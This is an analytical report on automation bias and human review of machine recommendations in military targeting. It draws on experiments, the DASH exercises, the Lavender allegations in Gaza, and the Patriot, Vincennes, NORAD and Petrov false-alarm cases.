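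A large volume of recommendations does harm even if each one gets its full six minutes. At the same error rate, more recommendations lead to more wrong strikes, and a staff that needs a longer list may have to search among less promising candidates. In the earlier example, the share of the machine's flags that are wrong rises from 5 to 32 per cent when rocket stores fall from half of all buildings to a tenth.

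Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of the Israeli military, said that its software had produced 100 targets in a day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza, compared with 50 a year previously. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these are rates of producing targets, not of attacking them. Still, a staff that receives 50 targets a year can spend a week on each, which is impossible at 100 a day.

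A deadline limits what evidence a reviewer can obtain. A reviewer with 20 minutes to check a single recommendation still cannot compare it with a satellite picture that arrives tomorrow. In air defence, the deadline depends on how soon the incoming missile will arrive, but for a strike on a fixed building, the commander usually sets the deadline and may be able to move it. Even on a day as busy as the first of the 2026 Iran war, most buildings on a target list would still have been there the next morning, though their contents might have gone.

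### Experiments with time pressure

Experiments give less clear support than one might expect for the common assumption that people accept more bad advice from machines when they are hurried. This is partly because some of the experiments did not vary the time available.

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied an aid for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. They gave 64 undergraduates printed tables of missiles and targets and asked them to circle the best missile to send to a newly discovered target. Each student did this once with ranked suggestions, supposedly from a computer, and once without. Half of the students got suggestions that were wrong because the computer's algorithm could not take a piece of intelligence into account.

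The suggestions made the students considerably faster (p < 0.001) but did not significantly change their overall accuracy (p = 0.222). Students made more errors when the suggestions were wrong than when they were right (p = 0.024). They spent no longer on the wrong suggestions, so the conflict with the intelligence does not seem to have made them stop and think. However, they had an extra fact to consider, which may have made their problem harder in any case.

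The experiment shows that advice can make people faster without making them more accurate. It did not test whether time pressure makes them accept bad advice, because everyone worked under the same conditions. Cummings and Guerlain still took the risk of bias seriously enough to decide that their next prototype would show which missiles could reach a target without recommending one.

Boussemart and colleagues, who belonged to the same MIT laboratory as Cummings, varied the time available for planning. Their participants assigned Tomahawk missiles to missions, either by hand or with software that produced a workable but usually imperfect plan. In the easier version, they had five minutes. In the harder version, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The researchers analysed results from 16 people, mostly MIT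 students, each of whom did both versions.

The odds of making more use of the software were about twice as high in the harder version (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Participants' overall performance did not change significantly, nor did the sequence of steps they followed. With 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in either. The new orders also required a second plan, so participants may have used the software more because they had more to do, not only because they were short of time.

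Using the software more was not a mistake here, because its plans never broke the fixed rules about warheads and navigation equipment, so participants had no serious error to catch. Several said afterwards that they should have used it after the new orders but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The participant with the best score in the harder version accepted the software's plan as good enough and then improved one pair of assignments. An experienced US Air Force officer in the group also trusted the software, while some students refused to use an unfamiliar algorithm.

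According to the University of Illinois' *Nudges for default decisions influenced by time constraints, study says* (2021), people who have no chance to think may accept a default they would otherwise have rejected. The study did not involve AI or soldiers, but a nomination that arrives already labelled "rocket storage" works much like a default. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, noted that a good default can be useful when people must decide in a split second, as in an emergency room.

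### Cognitive surrender and the 30-second limit

The largest of these experiments come from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They regard it as broader than automation bias because the person stops thinking the problem through, although the two would often look the same to an observer.

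Participants answered seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

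In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time, but that figure exaggerates its influence because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall of about 14 percentage points in correct answers is a better measure of the harm the faulty chatbot did.

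The second experiment split 485 people into two groups, one with no time limit and one with 30 seconds per puzzle. Puzzles not finished in time counted as wrong.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its answer when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed its answer when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
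| Frequent users' correct answers when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Frequent users' correct answers when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

People followed wrong answers about equally often with and without the time limit. They followed right answers somewhat less often with it, but the difference between its effects on right and wrong advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.102). The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that time pressure makes people more willing to accept bad advice. The limit did make them less accurate, regardless of the chatbot's advice.

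In Shaw and Nave's combined analysis, time pressure lowered accuracy by about 13.5 percentage points both without the chatbot and with an accurate one, which suggests that the accurate chatbot gave no protection. Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude that it protected people from some of the effects of time pressure. When the chatbot was right, frequent users did lose less accuracy than people who rarely consulted it, but participants chose how often to consult it, so the chatbot may not explain the difference.

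The design may also explain why time pressure did not increase reliance. Participants had to open the chatbot, type a question and read the reply, which used up some of their 30 seconds. A targeting screen already shows the recommendation, but checking it takes time. Boussemart's participants could get a plan quickly from the software, and they used it more under pressure. These results are all consistent with people in a hurry choosing whatever is quickest, but no experiment here tested that directly.

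The third experiment, with 450 people, replaced the time limit with immediate feedback and a small payment for each correct answer. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the share of its wrong answers they rejected rose from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, though they still followed more than half. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it is unclear which helped. A targeting staff could seldom provide feedback that quickly.

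Shaw suggested another reason for surrender in a Wharton Executive Education article (2026). Human experts usually show some uncertainty, which prompts listeners to evaluate what they hear. A target slide without caveats could also fail to prompt that evaluation, although the experiments did not compare the chatbot with a human adviser.

None of these studies tested a chain in which one person's review passes to the next, and none used a military sample, apart from the single Air Force officer at MIT. The West Point cadets described earlier also had to answer quickly, but no group there worked without a time limit. The effect of time pressure on a real targeting chain is therefore still largely inferred.

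### Machine-made plans in the DASH exercises

The US Air Force has tested machines against military personnel in a series of exercises called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes a two-week event at which military personnel, companies and Air Force developers built small programs to speed up decisions in battle.

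Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that in the second exercise, that August, machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone. The U.S. Department of War reports that two companies' systems each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and matched human accuracy. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and officials said one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

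The third exercise produced the strongest result in favour of AI. Participants had to propose courses of action (outline plans for dealing with a situation), in one scenario to protect a disabled Navy vessel that was drifting. People typically took about 19 minutes, and evaluators considered only 48 per cent of their options viable and tactically valid, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. AI systems took less than a minute, and the best of them achieved 97 per cent. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one algorithm produced more options than people did, in less time and with fewer errors.

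If these figures hold in real operations, a commander who picked one of the human options at random would get an unworkable plan about half the time, compared with three times in a hundred for the best machine. Insisting that people write the plans would then make decisions slower and worse. People can also benefit from working with the software. The Royal Australian Air Force, summarising a DASH experiment, reports that AI doubled the number of problems people could address and tripled the number of solutions, without lowering the quality of decisions.

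Fast planning could leave more time for checking. If a commander needs a plan within 20 minutes and the staff takes 19 to write one, only a minute remains to look for mistakes. A machine that writes the plan in one minute leaves 19. The benefit disappears if headquarters uses the saved time to handle more problems, and Air Force officials want to do at least some of that. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team responsible for DASH, said the second exercise's output would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously".

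The comparison sets the best machine's 97 per cent against a typical human performance of 48 per cent, so the average machine may have had a smaller advantage. The result would also be more convincing if the evaluators scored the options without knowing who or what had produced them. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the enthusiastic press release on the second exercise with another official's more measured assessment. Hallucinations are false or invented statements in an AI system's output.

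More importantly, a valid plan can still have the wrong target. The AI systems considered risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. A plan to strike the warehouse could be excellent in all these respects even if the rockets had left years ago. The DASH results are good evidence that software can help a hurried staff work out what to do, but much weaker evidence about whether it can find errors in the facts everyone starts from.

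There are also too many options for people to review them all. At six minutes each, 6,000 solutions would take 600 reviewer-hours. Nobody needs to read 300 solutions to one problem, but a person or a program has to choose the few that a commander sees. If the software chooses, good alternatives can disappear before anyone considers them, which is the problem Talbert described.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

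The best-known allegation of hurried review in wartime concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the system had marked people in Gaza as suspects with little human oversight. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had identified as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the early weeks of the war that began in October 2023.

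According to Fortune (2024), which summarised the investigation, developers trained Lavender on photographs, phone data, communication patterns and social-media connections. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants. The training data included some civil defence workers, so the system could have learned to associate ordinary emergency work with militancy.

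One officer said he spent about 20 seconds checking each proposed target and had "zero added value as a human", except as a stamp of approval. The officers also described an internal assessment in which about one identification in ten was wrong. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 would have been misidentified. Not all of them would necessarily have been killed, because the military did not attack everyone on the list.

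The 10 per cent figure presumably means that a tenth of the people Lavender flagged were not militants. It cannot mean that Lavender wrongly flagged a tenth of all civilians, since that would have produced around 200,000 names in a population of about two million. The figure would apply only to the cut-off score in use at the time of measurement. The sources also alleged that the military widened the search criteria in the first weeks of the war, which would probably have raised the share of errors.

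The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in a response to The Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it was permitted to attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of expected military advantage and civilian harm. In June 2024 the military gave a similar account of Habsora, or the Gospel, which suggests buildings and other objects as targets. It said an analyst had to investigate each suggestion and an authorised officer had to approve it.

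The military and the officers contradict each other on whether software predicted who was a militant. Their accounts of the review are easier to reconcile, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they said happened in practice. Elliott (2024) makes this argument in *Expedient or Reckless* and notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. He suggests that tools meant to assist analysis became a way of validating targets in the rush after the Hamas attack of 7 October. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan give a more favourable account, in which lawyers and senior intelligence officers later examined the software's suggestions and sometimes sent them back.

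Elliott also doubted that military lawyers could review targets diligently at the pace of the Israeli air force's campaign. The air force announced that it had struck 800 targets in the first 20 hours and 3,600 in the first 100, an average of 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that about ten lawyers were working on targeting at any one time.

His figures allow more time than the 20-second claim might suggest. Ten lawyers working for an hour on 36 targets could spend almost 17 minutes on each. That may be too little for a crowded neighbourhood, and it assumes they spent no time on proposals they rejected. But some targets had probably passed an earlier review, and the analyst's 20 seconds concerned a person's identity, not the whole legal assessment. The pace of the strikes therefore neither confirms nor refutes the officers' claim.

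In the comments below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected to its analysis. He argued that not every target file needs a lawyer, that intelligence and operations staff have good reasons to work closely together, and that anonymous sources should be treated with caution. He said he had taken part in thousands of such reviews, and that concerns he raised had several times averted strikes that would have killed or injured civilians. This is one person's recollection of Afghanistan, where he said the fighting was on a much smaller scale than in Gaza, but it supports the case for careful review. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October who needed immediate protection, and he doubted that all the targets were active rocket sites. If Elliott is right, much of the time pressure was the commanders' choice.

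The length of the list does not fully explain a 20-second review either. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which 20 analysts working 12-hour shifts could finish in less than a day. At six minutes per name, they would have needed about 15 days. But establishing whether someone is a combatant may take much longer, and at an hour per name they would have needed about five months. The dispute therefore depends on how many analysts there were and how much work each case required.

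Later reporting suggests that demand for targets drove at least part of the system. Two people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that Habsora quickly supplied hundreds of additional targets, which let the military continue its campaign without interruption. Their claim concerns buildings more than people, but it fits the idea that the military adjusted its supply of targets to the pace of the campaign instead of setting a pace its staff could review.

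Automation bias may have contributed, but the officers' accounts also point to orders and policy. Two of them alleged that early rules allowed attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* emphasises the people behind these decisions. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. On that view, the quick approvals were a formality that leaders had accepted, and an analyst who distrusted the software might have approved the same targets. +972 Magazine published both articles as well as the original allegations, so the articles do not independently confirm the allegations.

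Neither the 20-second review nor the 10 per cent error rate has been verified. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims without access to the military's systems. An investigator could use logs to check whether 20 seconds was typical or only one officer's experience, how often analysts rejected a name, and whether they opened any evidence besides Lavender's output. To check the error rate, the investigator would also need to know how the military chose the cases it assessed and how it decided who was really a militant.

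More time would not necessarily have solved the problem. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. It reviewed military publications describing methods that could link people to armed groups through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone or address, but it could not establish exactly which data Lavender used. People displaced by war often move house, lose phones and borrow them from relatives. An analyst with only those records could study them for an hour and still mistake a displaced civilian for a militant. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender violated international humanitarian law.

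## Machine errors in air defence and missile warning, 1979 to 2003

An air-defence crew whose screen shows an incoming missile may have only about a minute to decide whether to fire, and officers at a missile-warning centre may have only a few minutes more. Official investigators have examined several cases in which the screen, or the crew's reading of it, was wrong. People noticed some of these errors in time, but in other cases they killed friendly aircrew or airline passengers.

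### A Tornado over Kuwait

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, the crew of an American Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was heading straight for them. They sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no reply and fired. Their missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, whose members had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both forces.

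The crew had about a minute to decide. Patriot's software classifies an object by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF signal. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

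The software had classified the Tornado as a missile partly because it gave no identification reply, so when the crew checked and also got no reply, they had no new evidence that it was a missile. The check was still worth making, because a reply would have prevented the shootdown.

The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground staff had tested the encrypted signal, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but investigators found no firm evidence that the IFF had replied to any signal during the mission. The aircrew could not follow the procedure for a failed IFF because they did not know it had failed. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory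 factor, although they would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled both modes.

The crew had poor contact with people who had a better picture of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The investigators believed that a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had also not allowed for the areas the Patriots could fire into.

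The US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had focused on generic threats, with little on false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their reliance on the software was a form of automation bias, but the army had taught it to them and they had almost no other information. Reporting on a British minister's report on the loss, The Register (2004) quoted a description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology". But the Ministry of Defence summary describes the crew as fully trained and criticises what the training covered. A more experienced crew with the same rules, equipment and instructions might well have fired too.

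### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

On 2 April 2003 Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, examined both losses. According to its public summary, Patriots had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The summary gives no timeline for that engagement and says investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy battery. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the pilot's aircraft first.

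Part of the problem was that enemy missiles were rare. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If IFF had failed on one friendly flight in a hundred, 410 friendly aircraft and nine enemy missiles would have given no reply, so 98 per cent of the objects that did not reply would have been friendly. If one in a hundred of those aircraft also flew like a missile, the software would have labelled about four friendly aircraft as missiles, alongside the nine real ones, and roughly three labels in ten would have been wrong. The two failure rates are invented, but the flight and missile counts are the Board's. Anti-radiation missile labels were probably even more likely to be wrong, since the Board's summary mentions no attack by a real one.

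With about 60 batteries deployed, those flights also created up to 2.5 million possible encounters between a Patriot and a friendly aircraft. A fault that occurred once in a million encounters could therefore account for two losses.

The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises, and that Patriot batteries had weak links to other air-defence systems. It also criticised a largely automatic operating method that designers had intended for heavy missile attacks. Crews had learned to trust the software. SpaceNews summarised the findings by saying that the Patriots had too much autonomy, but the British investigators used "autonomous" differently, to describe a battery working apart from its headquarters. In the Tornado case the crew made the decision to fire, so a rule requiring a human to approve each launch would not have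 changed the outcome.

The Board recommended more oversight and control by operators. Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage. More operator control carries a risk, because a crew that pauses to look for a friendly aircraft has less time to stop a real missile. The pause also achieves little if the crew's display shows nothing that could distinguish the two.

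Someone outside the chain of command may occasionally have that information. The Register quotes a witness who saw a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in on a Patriot crew and shout "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The technician got the crew's attention, although he had no authority over the weapon.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had better information than the Patriot crew, but much of it never reached the captain correctly. On 3 July 1988 the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and his superiors' comments. Fogarty's team compared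 the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, and found that the two differed on almost every important point.

| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Mode III only, the type that civilian aircraft use | A brief Mode II code, associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Rising throughout, to 13,500 feet when the missile hit | Falling over roughly the last 15 nautical miles; 7,800 feet in the ship's later report |
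| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Path | Inside the assigned airway, just over three nautical miles from its centre | Leaving the usual route and moving into an attack position |

The F-14 label began with a badly designed control. Soon after the airliner took off, the identification supervisor selected its symbol on his screen. The symbol followed the aircraft towards the ship, but he had to move the area covered by his separate IFF indicator by hand, and he left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Military aircraft also used that airfield, and atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day. Fogarty concluded that the Mode II code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, in which case the supervisor attached a real signal to the wrong aircraft.

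The altitude error has no comparable technical explanation. The captain, Will Rogers, received correct figures until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a sailor who relayed data over the ship's internal circuit, then began calling out a falling altitude, although his own console would have shown it rising. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused the altitude and range figures. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which he unconsciously made the data fit his existing conviction that an F-14 was attacking. Three other crew members supported his report, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. The air controller supervisor later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell towards the sea.

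Rogers's air-warfare adviser did not check the console in front of him, which showed the airliner climbing. He testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Rogers was busy with a battle against Iranian gunboats and relied on the adviser. The task force commander, whose agreement Rogers sought before firing, had no usable live data link to the ship, so both officers with authority over the shot depended on what a few people in one room were saying.

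At least one person in that room objected when he saw the aircraft climbing. He jumped up and told Rogers and the adviser that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else challenged the F-14 label. On the frigate USS Sides, some 18 miles away, operators using their own equipment read the Mode III code and saw the altitude rising. One judged it to be an Iranian passenger flight. Another recalled that the two of them had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. The published report, which has many deletions, records no message from Sides correcting the identification.

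The flight lasted about seven minutes. Rogers made his decision roughly three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat, and 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report of a descent. That was enough time for the adviser to glance at a console, but probably not enough for the crews of two ships to resolve a disagreement.

### Automation bias, aversion or trust in colleagues

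Aegis did not identify the aircraft for the Vincennes crew, so the official record does not support the view of Kahn and colleagues that the crew showed algorithm aversion by rejecting a correct identification. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that identifying the type of aircraft was still a matter for human judgment. A crew member labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" soon after it appeared. Aegis correctly displayed a steady climb and a Mode III code, both of which fitted an airliner. But any aircraft can send Mode III, and American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use it and follow civilian routes.

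Automation bias better explains the F-14 label. The crew accepted a machine reading that appeared only once, even though the tactical information coordinator challenged the aircraft again and got only Mode III, which is close to a commission error. Automation bias does not explain the reported descent, which contradicted the machine's data. The adviser did not look at the display and trusted his colleagues to have read it properly, so his error was closer to responsibility diffusion than to excessive trust or distrust of the machine.

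The adviser's trust was not foolish in itself. Crowe argued that nobody can double-check everything in combat and that a watch team has to work as a unit. But General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the adviser should have confirmed a report that a missile launch might depend on, particularly as the person giving it grew more agitated.

The reviewers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft had left a partly military airfield, was flying straight towards the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the data from his combat system had been his only source. All three were American officers judging their own forces, so their view of the crew's conduct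 calls for caution. The tapes, which contradict the crew, are stronger evidence.

The crew also had reasons unrelated to software to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and the airliner took off 27 minutes late. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment around the room. The displays made matters worse. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to find the figure on a smaller console and work out whether it was rising. Crowe recommended a display that would indicate "ascending" or "descending". The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary promised to change the devices that display critical information on approaching targets.

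The mistaken account persisted after the engagement. In his first public statement, Crowe said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts all three claims with Fogarty's findings.

### False attacks on American screens

American missile-warning staff caught their machines' errors. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the country's nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the events for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

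SAC staff called NORAD, the American and Canadian command that analysed warning data, and learned that it had no sign of a launch. Meanwhile, the SAC duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display soon cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed aboard. SAC's screen then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's command centre received its own warning of submarine-launched missiles.

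Within minutes, staff at every command post had decided that the data were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the displays did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

Staff could compare sources because the system's designers had provided separate ones. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while ground radars track the missile itself, so something that deceives one will not necessarily deceive the other. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon. NORAD sent its analysis over another circuit, which carried all the false warnings.

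The cause was a faulty chip, which cost 46 cents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. NORAD tested its lines by continually sending messages in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly turned some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's staff could not see the false attack reports because they had no display of outgoing messages.

The same fault had caused a six-second false warning on 28 May, which staff immediately recognised as an anomaly. According to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from the defence secretary to President Carter, a program change made after 3 June was supposed to recognise the error if it returned. The change did not immediately recognise a similar error on 6 June. Hart and Goldwater explain that NORAD was running the system in the same configuration that day to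 try to reproduce the fault. Bomber crews again started their engines, and the direct displays from the sensors again showed no attack.

The SAC duty officer had orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, so the fact that crews started their engines does not prove that anyone believed the screen. After these incidents, SAC told him to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed first under most conditions. Aircrews could reverse an alert by shutting down their engines, which gave the original order a great advantage over a Patriot crew's irreversible decision to fire.

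The procedures also gave people regular opportunities to reject the machine's warnings. When data looked ambiguous, the four main command posts held a "missile display conference" to assess them. They held about 3,850 of these in 1979 and the first half of 1980, about seven a day, including 147 called because of a possible threat to North America. Four "threat assessment conferences", which brought in more senior officers, took place in the same period. A "missile attack conference", which would have included the president, had never taken place. These officers expected false indications and had practice in identifying them, whereas the Patriot crew's training had largely neglected false alarms.

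Procedures could also continue after people had found the error. On 3 June the Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. An airborne command post in the Pacific prepared to take off as part of the standard response, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

On 9 November 1979, someone accidentally introduced simulated data into NORAD's live computer system, which then indicated a mass attack. Staff may have found this alarm harder to dismiss, because a simulation should look more like a real attack than random twos do. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that NORAD officials recognised and corrected the error in only three minutes, but the warning may already have reached senior officials by then. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* relates that somebody woke Zbigniew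 Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to report a Soviet attack, and that he was about to call Carter when he learned that the report was false.

NORAD (1980) described four months of testing and analysis by a review board similar to those that examine aircraft accidents. Hart and Goldwater explain what caused the 1979 alarm but not how officers recognised it as false, so the role of separate sensors is clearer for June 1980. GAO had warned the Air Force of serious problems with NORAD's new system before the Air Force accepted it in September 1979, so computer trouble was no surprise in either year.

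NORAD later added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. GAO expected such changes to prevent false alerts like those of June 1980. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, but they worried that the controllers might not have recognised a real attack if false data had come just before it. Staff might dismiss a real warning if they dismiss several false ones a day.

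### Stanislav Petrov

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not pass it to his superiors as an attack. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov is the kind of person people imagine when they call for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons.

Petrov was right, but the evidence for why is much weaker than it is for the American alarms. The usual explanation comes from interviews years later, in which he recalled expecting a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles on his screen and having little confidence in the new system. He may have remembered his reasons as clearer than they were, just as an officer on the Vincennes remembered an altitude that the airliner reached only after the missile hit it. If his recollection is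 accurate, he checked the warning against his own understanding of how a war would start. This check was independent of the satellite, but it relied on a guess about the enemy's plans and would have failed against a small attack.

Petrov's case also depended more on one person's temperament than the false alarm of 3 June 1980 did. American controllers could point to empty sensor displays and agree by telephone, whereas Petrov, by his own account, had to rely mainly on his doubts about the warning. Another officer who saw the same screen but followed procedure more strictly could have reported an attack, leaving his superiors to find the error.

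### Time, evidence and the chance to object

The table leaves out the F/A-18 because the Defense Science Board's summary gives too little detail about it.

| Case | Time available | Independent evidence | Freedom to object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | Almost none at the battery; a wider picture existed elsewhere | The crew could hold fire, but their training favoured early engagement; headquarters was hard to reach | Two aircrew killed |
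| USS Vincennes, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | Correct data on the ship's own consoles and aboard USS Sides | One person suggested an airliner, without effect; the doubts aboard Sides stayed there | 290 people killed |
| NORAD simulation, 1979 | Minutes; NORAD recognised the error in about three | Satellites and radars, though their part in exposing the error is less clear | Formal conference between command posts | Error caught |
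| NORAD chip, June 1980 | Minutes | Direct sensor data on separate circuits, and conflicting displays | Telephone calls and formal conferences; bomber crews could stand down | Error caught, after crews had started engines |
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes, by his account | Mainly his own expectations, by his account | He could withhold the warning, at some personal risk | Error caught |

The time available does not fully separate the failures from the successes, since Rogers had about as long as NORAD's officers needed in 1979. Evidence mattered more when people could see it without asking for it, as SAC staff could when they compared two displays. Aboard the Vincennes, the correct altitude was also available independently of the coordinator's spoken reports, but somebody had to look down at a console to see it. In the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, correct information aboard the AWACS likewise failed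 to reach the pilots who needed it.

The warning centres also had an easier decision in that they could prepare for an incoming attack without launching their own, while Rogers and the Patriot crew had to either fire or accept a risk to their own lives. Better evidence might not have removed that pressure.

People caught three of these five machine errors, but the cases are too unusual to show how often people catch such errors in general. They became famous because people died or because nuclear war seemed possible. Before June 1980 NORAD did not record how often its computers or communications equipment sent out false data, though its spokesmen guessed that it might be two or three times a year. The public record on Patriot does not include a count of friendly aircraft that the software mislabelled but crews did not fire on. If the crew in Kuwait had held fire, the Tornado would have landed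 a few minutes later, and there would probably have been no inquiry.

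## Two intelligence errors in the 2026 Iran war, one missed and one caught

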